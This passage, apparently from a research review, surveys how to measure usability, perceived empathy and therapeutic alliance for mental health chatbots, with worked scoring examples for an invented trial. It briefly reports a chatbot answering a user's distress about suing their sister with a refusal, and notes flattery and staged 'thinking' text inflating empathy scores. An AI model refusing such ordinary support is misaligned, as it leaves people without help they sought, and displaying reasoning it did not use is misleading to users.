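Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues (2019), in *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, gave the System Usability Scale (SUS), User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) and Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) to 30 healthy adults who had tried WeightMentor, a chatbot for people keeping weight off. WeightMentor averaged 84.8 on the SUS but 76.2 on the CUQ, so judging a CUQ score against the SUS average of 68 would be misleading, even though both scales run to 100. The SUS result is also hard to interpret, because the data behind that average included no chatbots.

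SUS and UEQ scores together accounted for 80% of the variance in CUQ scores. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the other 20% may reflect qualities specific to chatbots. It could also be random error, which would account for 20% of the variance in a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8.

Evidence that the CUQ is valid is still limited. Ulster University tested it with 26 people and three chatbots, which experts had ranked as good, average and poor, and reports that the scores were consistent with the ranking. In *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale*, participants rated the same chatbots again two weeks later to check that their answers were stable. Telling a good chatbot from a poor one is a fairly easy test, and a service choosing between two decent products needs a scale that can detect smaller differences. Some items also suit older programs best. An LLM seldom fails to recognise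 what someone types, so almost any LLM chatbot will probably do well on the item about recognising input.

Researchers have nevertheless used the CUQ in at least one trial, of the chatbot Amanda. *The Chatbot Usability Scale* presents a 15-item alternative, the BUS-15, which covers aspects such as conversational efficiency. Its developers also call for further validation.

### Experience, engagement and acceptability

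The UEQ measures more than ease of use. People rate the product on a seven-point range between pairs of opposite words, such as "attractive" and "unattractive". The evaluator converts each answer to a number from −3 (worst) to 3 (best) and averages the answers within six scales: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy the product is to learn), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. The *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (Schrepp, 2023) treats averages above 0.8 as positive and those below −0.8 as negative. Averages above 2 are very rare, because people disagree and many avoid extreme answers. The handbook also provides a benchmark of 452 product evaluations, in which the best 10% of results on a scale count as excellent and the worst 25% as bad.

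The developers chose the word pairs using ratings of products such as statistics software and mobile phone address books, and some pairs fit a mental health chatbot poorly. *Items of the short version of the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ)* lists eight pairs, including "boring" and "exciting", but a student having a panic attack may not want an exciting chatbot. Schrepp warns that users of social networks may take "secure", which is about feeling in control, to mean that their data is safe. Students confiding in a chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

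The User Engagement Scale measures how deeply people invest themselves in using a product. *A practical approach to measuring user engagement* (O'Brien, Cairns and Hall, 2018) shortens the original 31-item scale, which came from surveys of online shoppers, to 12 items covering focused attention, perceived usability, aesthetic appeal and reward. The evaluator reverses the scores for the negatively worded usability items, then averages all 12. High engagement is good for a shop but may be bad for a chatbot's users. For example, a student who loses track of time talking to a chatbot late at night may be sleeping badly because of it.

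O'Brien and colleagues also caution that a subset of the items measures only a component of engagement. *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022) omitted the items on appearance because it was a study of conversation. That was reasonable, but its average of 3.4 out of 5 is therefore not comparable with scores from the full short form.

Acceptability ratings are the closest measure of whether people want this kind of help, but they vary most between studies. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* (Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues, 2024) used the five-item Acceptability E-scale, designed for health software, but repeated one question for each of the four techniques its chatbot taught. Totals from such adapted scales are hard to compare, so evaluators should report the answers to each question.

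### First impressions of an LLM chatbot

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) shows how much these measures can differ for one product. Spring Health, an American mental health company, recruited 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to try its early LLM chatbot for two weeks. It excluded people who were in therapy or had recently had suicidal thoughts. The developers revised the chatbot between three successive groups of participants.

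Usability averaged 75.0 on an adapted System Usability Scale, a good score. After a week, most participants trusted the chatbot to respond appropriately. But only about 40% agreed that its responses helped their mental health, and fewer than half liked interacting with it. Fewer than half also felt able to use it consistently and correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the usability score.

The main complaints were about personalisation and depth. About 65% of users first rated personalisation as neutral or negative, and the ratings fell further over the following week. People called the conversations "robotic" and "circular". One said the chatbot "just kept asking the same questions", and another disliked that every reply began with their name.

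Graupensperger argues that clarifying questions can feel repetitive but are part of good therapy, and that people expected instant advice like ChatGPT's. The argument has some merit, since useful CBT exercises can be hard work, but it doesn't justify the chatbot's repeated use of the same wording. The company's own employees also wrote the paper.

Among participants who started with at least mild anxiety, the average GAD-7 score fell from 10.4 to 9.2 over the two weeks. Depression scores fell by a similar amount, and the standardised effect size was 0.32 for both. The Graupensperger study had no comparison group, so this figure may include improvement that would have happened anyway and is not directly comparable to the similar d of 0.3 in the invented trial.

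The participants with the worst symptoms improved most, which Graupensperger considers promising. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did nothing. People with very high symptom scores have often been measured in an unusually bad week, and their next scores tend to be closer to their normal level.

People who at first found the replies more personalised improved somewhat more (absolute correlation 0.29), as did those who felt that the chatbot understood their needs (0.22). But four of the seven first impressions, including trust and feeling heard, had no clear link with improvement.

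Payment makes all these results harder to interpret. Participants received $50 for each week in which they used the chatbot for an hour, and up to $275 altogether. Some said they used it mainly to reach the threshold. The 95% completion rate for the final survey is therefore weak evidence of how many people would keep using the chatbot unpaid.

### How good scores mislead

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people give top marks that a questionnaire cannot separate good products from better ones. For example, a user who gives a chatbot 100 on the SUS cannot give an improved version a higher score. Chatbots are prone to this effect because most people already know how to send a message. Holmes and colleagues found that users of WeightMentor hardly got any faster at a task after their second attempt.

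Scores can also rise because dissatisfied or less confident people have left. Kopka, Camacho and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring how informed mental health app selection may impact user engagement*, asked people to choose a mental health app and rate it on four SUS statements. The ratings were high from the start. Between the first survey and the sixth week, the median answer to the statement about feeling confident with the app rose from 4 to 5, while the number of respondents fell from 178 to 53. The rise may reflect who stayed rather than any change in how easy the apps were to use, since 74% of respondents at first could connect a device to Wi-Fi and teach someone else to do it, compared with 92% of those still answering at week six. Evaluators should compare the first and last scores of the same people, and report separately the early scores of those who later left.

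Novelty can raise scores too, because people enjoy trying something new. Most usability tests last under an hour, when users are still at their most curious. The fall in Spring Health's personalisation ratings after one week fits this explanation, though people may have needed several conversations to notice the repetition. Novelty can also lower scores. Schrepp advises letting users get used to a redesigned product before collecting ratings, since the change itself may annoy them. The counselling service could collect ratings in weeks one, four and eight to see whether early enthusiasm or irritation lasts.

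Even a lasting high usability score may be unrelated to how well a chatbot treats symptoms. Karkosz and colleagues randomly assigned 81 young adults with mild symptoms to use either Fido, a Polish CBT chatbot that users in earlier research had found friendly, or chapters of a self-help book. After two weeks, depression and anxiety had fallen in both groups. Despite Fido's ease of use, the groups did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either.

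Users may also overlook a chatbot's mistakes. In a study by He and colleagues, smokers rated a chatbot's communication at about 4.1 out of 5, yet the transcripts showed that it had misunderstood some of them and given wrong answers.

### Open questions and think-aloud sessions

A low SUS score does not show a developer what to fix, and a product with a high score can still have many faults. In a think-aloud session, a person says what they are seeing, thinking and trying to do while they use the product. Holmes and colleagues gave each participant a task, asked how easy they expected it to be, recorded them talking through it, and then asked how easy it had been. From these recordings and written feedback, they identified 53 usability problems in a chatbot whose SUS score was in the top 5% of products.

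One usability study estimated that it takes about 26 people to find nearly all of a chatbot's problems, far more than the five to eight usually recommended for conventional software. The estimate is rough, because the study tested only 30 people and the result depends on the order in which they were counted. It still suggests that five participants are too few, perhaps because each conversation takes a different course.

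The think-aloud method works better with invented problems than with real ones. Few students will describe a real worry to a chatbot while a researcher films their hands, and those who do may leave out whatever embarrasses them. The service could give students a made-up situation, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, and ask about their own troubles later in private. It should hand out the questionnaires straight after the task, as Schrepp recommends, because talking with the researcher first can change the ratings.

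Open questions can reveal what a laboratory session misses. A student who enjoyed chatting but changed nothing can say so when asked, "What did you do differently after your last conversation?" Asking again in week eight shows whether the novelty has worn off, and a short message to students who have stopped using the chatbot reaches people the final questionnaire would miss.

The answers can also reveal problems that the developers caused. Spring Health's first group asked for guidance on how long a session should last, so the company introduced timed sessions, and people in the next two groups complained that the timer cut them off mid-discussion. The researchers had an LLM sort such comments into themes three times and kept the themes that recurred. Repeated runs show that the LLM is consistent, but it could miss the same complaint every time. There were 125 participants, so a person could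 have read every answer to check for missed complaints.

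## Measuring whether users feel understood

A student can find a chatbot easy to use and still feel that it misunderstood them, so the counselling service in the invented trial has to measure perceived empathy separately from ease of use. Most published comparisons of chatbots with human professionals instead rely on the opinions of people reading replies to somebody else's problem.

### Understanding a feeling, sharing it and responding to it

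*Empathy by Design* (2025), a review of mental health chatbots, divides empathy into three parts: cognitive empathy is understanding another person's perspective, affective empathy is sharing their feelings, and compassionate empathy is wanting to help. Suppose a student has stopped answering her mother's calls because she is ashamed of failing an exam. A friend with cognitive empathy would realise that she is ashamed rather than angry, one with affective empathy would feel some of the shame too, and one with compassionate empathy might offer to sit beside her while she rings home. People can have one of these without the others; a swindler, for example, may understand a victim's fears but have no wish to relieve them.

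The review argues that an LLM can carry out cognitive empathy, because modelling someone's perspective does not require emotions, but can only simulate the other parts of empathy. Some philosophers would not call any of this empathy unless the LLM were conscious. Evaluators can leave that dispute open because a perceived empathy questionnaire records how users interpreted the chatbot's behaviour, so a chatbot can score well whether or not it feels anything. ELIZA, for example, comforted people by turning their sentences into questions. LLMs have learned far more sympathetic language from human writing, and developers train them further to give the replies that human raters prefer, which rewards warmth.

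The empathy an outsider finds in a chatbot's text (expressed empathy) can differ from the empathy the user perceives. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected office workers' conversations with LLMs and the workers' comments. One chatbot warned a user that its examples were simplified and left out some cases. An outside reader would probably see a routine disclaimer, but the user took it as a sign that the chatbot had considered the request from several angles.

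Another user, who was worried about making progress on several projects, told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more. A reader checking for an apology would have found one, but the user called the empathy superficial and said that the same exchange with a person would have felt invalidating.

### The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale

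Researchers used to measure the perceived empathy of chatbots and robots mainly by rewording questionnaires about human empathy, often without checking that the new versions worked. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* from scratch. They interviewed 18 specialists, mostly in human-computer interaction, and turned the interviews into 100 candidate statements. Eight other experts rated each statement's relevance, which cut the list to 45. The researchers and four more experts then discussed the wording and reduced the list to 38.

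Next, 324 people recruited online each read or listened to one of 18 short scenarios and imagined being the user. The scenarios covered nine situations, each in an empathic and an unempathic version. In the mental health situation, the empathic chatbot talked with the user about their emotional problems and offered support, while the unempathic one asked multiple-choice questions. The researchers analysed participants' ratings of the statements using factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They kept twelve statements, in two groups.

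Another 396 people watched videos of four new scenarios, bringing the total to 22 scenarios. The researchers used the first 200 people's answers to test the two-group structure, and dropped two more statements as a result. Answers from another 100 people confirmed the ten-statement version, and the last 96 also filled in other questionnaires for comparison.

Six of the ten statements form a factor called emotional responsiveness, such as "The system sympathized with me." The other four form a factor called understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my needs." People answer by moving a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), and the statements appear in random order. Suppose one student in the invented trial answers like this:

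| Factor | Statement (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | Took my state of mind into account | 70 |
| Emotional responsiveness | Seemed emotionally intelligent | 60 |
| Emotional responsiveness | Expressed emotions | 30 |
| Emotional responsiveness | Sympathised with me | 55 |
| Emotional responsiveness | Was interested in me | 65 |
| Emotional responsiveness | Helped me cope with an emotional situation | 50 |
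| Understanding and trust | Understood my goals | 80 |
| Understanding and trust | Understood my needs | 75 |
| Understanding and trust | I trusted it | 60 |
| Understanding and trust | Understood my intentions | 85 |

The first six answers add up to 330, so emotional responsiveness is 330 / 6 = 55. The other four add up to 300, so understanding and trust is 300 / 4 = 75. With the published weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 75 = 63. Since the weights match each factor's share of the ten statements, the total is the average of all ten answers.

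There is no benchmark for judging whether a total of 63 is good. The closest comparison is the average totals for the four videos: 75.5 for a robot that encouraged the user during a board game, 60.6 for an empathic voice assistant in an office, 33.0 for an app that logged moves in the game and 16.3 for ordinary office software. Only about 25 people rated each video, and none of the four products offered mental health support.

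The averages that Schmidmaier and colleagues published for understanding and trust on these videos are too low to produce the published totals, so they need correcting before evaluators compare their own results with them. The averages match the totals only if the sum of the four answers was divided by six instead of four. Multiplying by 1.5 corrects this and raises the board game app's average from 37.3 to about 56. The same app averaged only 17.7 for emotional responsiveness. So people can feel that a program understands what they want while seeing little feeling in it. Reporting only the total of 33 would hide this difference.

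### How far to trust a PETS score

PETS has high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96. When 51 people rated the videos again 12 weeks later, their total scores correlated at 0.89 with their earlier ones, though the understanding and trust factor was less stable, at 0.67. Scores on both factors correlated at only about 0.1 with the System Usability Scale, so PETS measures more than how easy a product is to use.

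The scale is harder to separate from human-likeness. Its factors correlated at about 0.35 with a questionnaire on how human a system seems, but with only 96 people, the true overlap could be much larger. A chatbot with a name, a face and a chatty manner might therefore score higher without understanding users any better.

Participants in these tests imagined using a system they had only heard, read or watched, and none was describing a problem of their own. Nobody has shown from these data that PETS scores predict whether people return to a chatbot or recover. All ten statements are favourable, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will give high scores. Flattery may also raise scores, so evaluators need a separate measure such as the Social Sycophancy Scale.

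The statement "The system expressed emotions" creates a dilemma for mental health chatbots in particular. A chatbot that is careful never to claim feelings may score close to 0 on it, which could lower its total by up to ten points. Some of the empathic systems in the scenarios instead told users that they knew how something felt. The counselling service could reasonably keep the statement so that its totals remain comparable with those of other studies, but report the answers to it separately.

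### Choosing between instruments

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure comes from medicine. Patients rate a clinician on ten items from 1 to 5, for a total of 10 to 50. CARE has been tested far more than PETS, but some of its wording fits only a human clinician. One item, for example, is about whether the doctor was really listening rather than looking at notes or a computer.

The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, which dates from the 1960s, measures how clients see their relationship with a therapist. It covers the therapist's empathic understanding, regard for the client, constancy of that regard and genuineness. It suits relationships that have had time to develop, but questions about genuineness are hard to answer about a chatbot.

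With the Empathy Scale for Human-Computer Communication (ESHCC), someone who took no part in the conversation reads the transcript and rates ten features, such as warmth and responsiveness, from 1 to 7. The scale's developers adapted it from one for observers of psychotherapy. Several people can rate the same conversation, so the result depends less on one person's judgement.

One of the ten features is whether the chatbot avoids claiming experiences it cannot have had. A chatbot that told a student that it also lay awake before exams would score lower on this feature, though the claim might raise its PETS score. Schmidmaier and colleagues point out that the ESHCC's developers had not yet validated it.

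SENSE-7 is a data set and a method of collecting ratings in which users judge each reply they received and the conversation as a whole.

| Question | Instrument | Who rates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users feel better understood by one version of a chatbot than by another? | PETS | Users, after using it | 0 to 100 |
| Do patients find a chatbot as empathic as a clinician in a single consultation? | CARE, with some items reworded | Patients, about both | 10 to 50 |
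| How does a chatbot compare with a therapist over several weeks? | Barrett-Lennard, empathic understanding items | Clients, about both | −3 to 3 for each item |
| Which of two sets of transcripts reads as more empathic? | ESHCC | Several outside readers | 1 to 7 for each item |
| Which reply made a user feel misunderstood? | SENSE-7 ratings | Users, reply by reply | 1 to 5 for each dimension |

### Rating every reply

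Suh and colleagues reviewed definitions and scales of empathy and settled on seven dimensions: affective understanding (of feelings), cognitive understanding (of the person's point of view), appropriate responses, concern for the user, interest, understanding of context, and continuity with earlier conversations. They asked employees of a large technology company to use an LLM chatbot for everyday needs over about four weeks. Each person used one of four chatbots without knowing which. The 109 people who completed the study had 695 conversations, of which 30% were about personal issues, 26% about issues at work and the rest about tasks such as writing.

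Users rated each reply from very poor (1) to very good (5) after the conversation ended, so the ratings did not interrupt it. They could also mark empathy as not relevant to a reply, and did so for more than half of the replies. Scoring every reply for empathy would therefore include many that users did not think needed any.

When users rated at least one reply as poor on any dimension, they rated the whole conversation 0.66 points lower for empathy on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot and the user's characteristics. The difference between conversations with and without a poorly rated reply was large (Cohen's d = 1.14). Conversations with a poorly rated reply were also somewhat longer (11.7 exchanges compared with 9.5), which gave the chatbot more chances to reply poorly. The same person rated both the replies and the conversation, so users who were annoyed by the end may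 have marked individual replies down.

The comments show what the bad replies were like. One user wrote about guilt and heartbreak over suing their own sister. The chatbot said it could not help and recommended a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The user accepted the recommendation but objected that the chatbot had answered a cry for help with a refusal. Another user had mentioned cutting a dog's walks short, and felt heard when the chatbot brought this up later. A developer could not learn about either reply from an average for the whole conversation.

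The seven dimensions were less useful as separate scores because their ratings rose and fell together so closely (an alpha of 0.94 for whole conversations) that they behaved like one scale. Only 8% of the replies rated on all seven were poor on one dimension and good on another. A low rating for continuity alone is a useful clue about a particular reply, but a chatbot's average scores on the seven dimensions would probably all give much the same information.

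Rating replies this way is also a lot of work. The average conversation had ten exchanges, and users rated each reply overall and on every dimension, which makes 80 ratings. A student who has just described a panic attack should not have to give that many. The counselling service could instead ask which reply helped most, which helped least, and why. Having an LLM rate the replies would lose a great deal. When Suh and colleagues gave one the full conversations, it only roughly reproduced the users' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.37).

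### Chatbots against health professionals

The evidence that chatbots seem more empathic than professionals comes mainly from raters who were not part of the conversations. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of which tested ChatGPT. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. In the other two, both on dermatology, the professionals did better.

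The review pooled 13 studies and found a standardised difference of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This difference is roughly two points on a ten-point scale. It means that a randomly chosen reply by ChatGPT would be rated higher than a randomly chosen reply by a professional about 73% of the time.

Results varied widely between studies, from −0.99 (professionals clearly ahead) to 2.08. Real differences between the studies accounted for 97% of this variation, so the average of 0.87 is a poor guide to what the next study would find. The nine comparisons with GPT-4 averaged 1.03, while the four with the older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.51, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no difference from professionals.

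The only study with a validated measure used CARE to compare ChatGPT with neurologists. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on the 10-to-50 scale, or 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest of the results that favoured it. One study cannot show that better measurement explains the smaller difference, but the result makes the larger differences in other studies look less reliable.

Length may account for part of ChatGPT's advantage. *Empathy by Design* cites a comparison in which ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and clinicians' replies averaged 52. In another of the pooled studies, medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathic than plastic surgery staff's, but the difference was no longer significant when ChatGPT's replies were brief. Users may care less about length than outside raters do. Suh and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of replies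 and their recipients' ratings.

Nobody in the 15 studies rated a reply to their own message. Only one study looked at requests for mental health support. The requests came from Reddit, and the raters were a psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist. They gave GPT-4 an advantage of 0.97 over licensed professionals, but the people who wrote the posts might have rated the replies differently.

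A person in distress knows things that an outside observer can't see when judging a chatbot's reply. They know what they left out of their message, whether everyone they know has already given them the same reassurance, and whether they have the energy to read 200 words. They also read the reply as part of a conversation, where a warm message may seem hollow once the chatbot has repeated it three times. Most of these studies evaluated replies in isolation.

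Even people with the relevant illness may disagree with professionals about how empathic the same text is. In one of the studies, on lupus, specialists found ChatGPT's Chinese answers significantly more empathic than those of human doctors, while patients saw no clear difference. For the English answers, patients preferred ChatGPT and specialists saw no clear difference. An evaluator who consulted only one group in one language could have reached either conclusion.

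### Therapists who knew they were competing

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with human experts under fairer conditions than a comparison with busy doctors answering strangers online. The researchers recruited 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and told them they were competing with ChatGPT. Each expert had a month to reply to nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Other experts in the group then voted for the best human reply to each scene. The researchers likewise chose the best of several replies by GPT-4, which had instructions describing what good therapy involves.

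830 American adults judged the winning replies. For each scene, a participant saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, and guessed who had written it. They also rated five statements from 1 to 7: that the reply showed understanding of the speaker, was caring, was right for therapy, was relevant to people of different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say. The ratings add up to a score of 5 to 35. The researchers wrote this short measure for the study, and it covers more than empathy.

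The panel rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the therapists', with averages of 27.72 and 26.12 on a scale that spans 30 points. The difference of 1.6 points is about a third of a point per statement. The paper reports a very large effect, with a d of 1.63, but elsewhere it gives standard deviations of about 3 points for the ratings, which would make d only about 0.5.

ChatGPT's replies were again longer, by about 90%, and more positive in tone. When the researchers classified the replies with software, ChatGPT's also scored as more empathic (d = 0.75). After they adjusted for length and types of word, the estimate fell to 0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The sample of 36 replies is too small to establish whether length was the cause.

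The participants were onlookers too, and only 18% had ever been to couple therapy. A reply to a written scene leaves out most of what a couple therapist does, such as noticing that one partner has gone quiet. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT can write a single therapeutic-sounding reply as well as an expert can, but it does not show that couples would feel better understood by it over a course of therapy.

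### What people believe about the author

Participants in the contest were only slightly better than chance (50%) at guessing who had written a reply, correctly identifying 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's. But they gave higher ratings to replies they attributed to a therapist, which averaged 29.46, than to those they attributed to ChatGPT, which averaged 23.78. This 5.7-point gap is more than three times the gap in average ratings between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote.

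| Real author | Participants believed a therapist wrote it | Participants believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |

Hatch and colleagues interpret participants' lower ratings of replies they believed ChatGPT had written as a bias against ChatGPT. However, participants judged for themselves who wrote each reply, and some may have disliked a reply first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Researchers have to assign the author labels at random to find out whether the belief itself changes the rating.

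TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment, published in *MIS Quarterly*, in which Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people messages between a therapist and a hypothetical client with depression. They told two groups that the therapist was human and two that it was a chatbot. The messages were identical, but people who thought a chatbot had sent them found them more judgemental.

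This is surprising, since several of the users interviewed by Song and colleagues and by Purohit and Heuer had turned to chatbots to avoid judgement. The findings are compatible, however, because the interviewees had chosen to use a chatbot and were describing their own conversations, while Raimi's participants, though described as "patients" in the headline, were reading about an invented client. People who expect a machine to judge them may never become users, so interviews with users would miss them.

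Raimi argues that because a chatbot has no experience of life, a remark about how hard loneliness must be sounds insincere and fails to validate the person. He suggests that chatbots stop claiming to know how someone feels, and instead acknowledge that they have not been through it and offer what has helped others. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to one wording or the other.

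In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an LLM but labelled as either human or AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them.

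In nearly all of the studies comparing chatbots with health professionals, raters did not know which replies came from a chatbot. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* warns that the chatbots' advantage might shrink if raters knew, and cites work by Perry and colleagues on online emotional support in which the advantage disappeared once users learned that AI had helped to write the replies. Blind ratings are the right way to compare wording, but they overestimate how empathic a chatbot will seem to students who know what they are talking to.

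### Raising the score without changing the advice

Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) used PETS to test whether this display affects perceived empathy. They asked 234 American adults to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot answered each message with one suggestion. GPT-4o generated all the suggestions, with the same instructions for every participant.

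One group first saw the chatbot's displayed thinking for five seconds, a sentence or two about wanting to be supportive and to validate the person's feelings. Another group saw a similar statement about relying on evidence and expertise, and the third saw no thinking. The researchers had the model write these statements separately to convey particular values, so they were not a record of how it arrived at its suggestion.

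| Average score, 0 to 100 | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| PETS total | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |

Emotional thinking raised the total by almost ten points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with no thinking. It also produced higher emotional responsiveness than expert thinking. Expert thinking raised understanding and trust compared with no thinking, but its effect on the total was not statistically clear. As with the board game app, reporting the factors separately revealed a difference that the total hid.

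The comparison between the two kinds of thinking is easier to interpret than the comparison with no thinking, because people who saw no thinking also missed the five-second pause and had less to read. Some participants took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their situation carefully. However, some called the emotional version patronising or fake, and one was disappointed when an ordinary suggestion followed such a sympathetic introduction.

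In the experiment, a few sentences about good intentions raised perceived empathy, although the instructions for producing the advice stayed the same. The groups did not differ clearly in how competent they found the chatbot or in whether they wanted to use it again. A company could therefore raise its PETS score this way without improving how well its chatbot understands users. Each person had only two brief exchanges, and the effect might fade once users had seen similar statements many times.

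### Who rates, what they know and when they answer

The counselling service wants to know whether its students feel understood, so the students should do the rating. Outside raters are still useful before the trial. The clinicians who check the chatbot's replies to the test messages can also rate how warm those replies are, and reject a version that is cold or dismissive. If the service reports these ratings, it should describe them as ratings of expressed empathy and say who gave them.

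Students should know that they are talking to a chatbot. Hiding this would be dishonest, and the ratings would no longer apply once the service offered the chatbot openly. If the service compares two versions, it should describe both in the same words, since calling one "our new empathic assistant" could by itself make their ratings differ.

Comparing the chatbot's replies with counsellors' replies would need a more elaborate design. The service could randomly assign both who wrote each reply and who participants are told wrote it. Replies from each source would be labelled as a counsellor's for some participants and as a chatbot's for others, giving four groups and separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the label. Because half of the labels would be false, the service should use invented problems and volunteers who are told the truth afterwards, never students seeking help.

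PETS would not be very useful for comparing the chatbot with the e-book in the main trial. A book cannot show interest in its reader or learn the reader's intentions, so it would score badly even if it helped a lot. The service should give PETS only to the chatbot group and use it to compare versions of the chatbot or to track how students' impressions change.

When students are asked affects what their answers mean. Straight after a conversation, they remember the details but may be reacting mostly to the last reply. At the end of week eight, they can judge whether they felt understood throughout, but some of those who felt misunderstood will have stopped using the chatbot. The service could send PETS with the user experience ratings in weeks one, four and eight, and ask anyone who stops using the chatbot which reply helped least.

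The service should also expect imprecise results. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, PETS totals had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that spread, an average from 100 students would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If the service split those students between two versions of the chatbot, the margin of error for the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the effect of the emotional thinking.

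## Measuring the therapeutic alliance

A student can feel that a chatbot understands her and still see no point in the exercises it offers. PETS would not detect this because it has no item on whether the exercises suit her. Alliance questionnaires measure agreement about the work as well as the relationship, so the counselling service in the hypothetical trial should use one alongside PETS.

### Goals, tasks and bond

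Most alliance questionnaires follow a model that the psychologist Edward Bordin published in 1979. It has three parts: the goals the client hopes to achieve, the tasks that client and therapist agree to carry out, and the bond of trust and confidence between them. Suppose a student's goal is to sit her final exams without panicking. Her counsellor suggests she write down her anxious predictions and check later whether they came true. If she trusts the counsellor enough to admit she skipped this for a week, they have a good bond. She may still think the exercise is a waste of time, in which case they disagree about the task.

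Bordin expected the model to apply wherever a person seeking change works with a "change agent". *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties* (Paap, Karel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 66 studies of the best-known alliance questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), and found that researchers had since used the model in physiotherapy, education and child protection. The original WAI of 1989 had 36 items. The Short Revised version (WAI-SR) has 12, four for each part of Bordin's model.

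### Scoring the WAI-SR

People answer each item from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). The evaluator averages the four answers for each part, then averages all 12 for the total. Suppose one student in the invented trial answers like this:

| Part | Statement (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | The chatbot likes me | 4 |
| Bond | The chatbot and I respect each other | 4 |
| Bond | The chatbot appreciates me | 5 |
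| Bond | It cares about me even when I do things it does not approve of | 4 |
| Goals | We collaborate on setting goals | 3 |
| Goals | We are working towards goals we both agreed on | 3 |
| Goals | We agree on what is important for me to work on | 3 |
| Goals | We understand which changes would be good for me | 2 |
| Tasks | I am clearer about how I might change | 3 |
| Tasks | I have new ways of looking at my problem | 2 |
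| Tasks | What I do with it will help me change | 3 |
| Tasks | We are working on my problem in the right way | 3 |

The bond answers add up to 17, an average of 4.25. The goal answers and the task answers each add up to 11, an average of 2.75. All 12 answers together add up to 39, an average of 3.25.

This student's total is a middling 3.25 because she likes the chatbot a great deal but doubts that it is helping her with the right things. Warmer replies would not help her, so the developers should check whether the chatbot lets her choose what to work on and explains what the exercises are for. Another student could score 3.25 by answering 3 or 4 throughout, and the same changes might not help him.

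Real users show a milder version of this pattern. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports the average score for each item. The highest was 4.40, for "Wysa and I respect each other", and the lowest was 2.92, for being clearer about how to change.

The gap between bond and the other two parts of the alliance is easier to trust than a gap between goals and tasks. Some of the studies that Paap and colleagues reviewed found three separate factors in people's answers, but others found only two, with goals and tasks combined. People who agree with a therapist about the goals of therapy usually also agree about the tasks for reaching them.

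### How well the WAI works with human therapists

About 70% of alliance studies use the WAI, according to Meier's (2023) *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research*, and researchers often call it well established. But Meier also reports, summarising the review by Paap and colleagues, that most studies lacked good evidence that the items cover the right content, fall into the expected factors or give reliable scores. The evidence on whether WAI scores differ from measures of other things was conflicting.

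Paap and colleagues also counted 44 versions of the questionnaire, with four kinds of answer scale. Average scores were high in most studies, which makes it hard to distinguish a good alliance from an excellent one. The developers of the WAI-SR dropped the negatively worded items, which made the remaining answers fit the three-part model better. Without those items, people who tend to agree with any statement will score high, as they will on PETS.

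Alliance subscales can be unreliable even when patients are rating a human therapist. In *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used the WAI-SR, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for tasks and 0.76 for bond but only 0.66 for goals. Patients' satisfaction and recovery may also affect their ratings.

### Replacing "therapist" with "app"

To adapt the WAI-SR for a chatbot, researchers usually replace the therapist's name with the chatbot's in each item, which changes what some of the items mean. A therapist may or may not like a client, and can give their own view of the alliance in the therapist's version of the WAI. A chatbot's user can only guess what "the chatbot likes me" would mean. After similar conversations, one student may answer 1 because she thinks a program can't like anybody, while another may answer 5 because the chatbot's messages sound affectionate.

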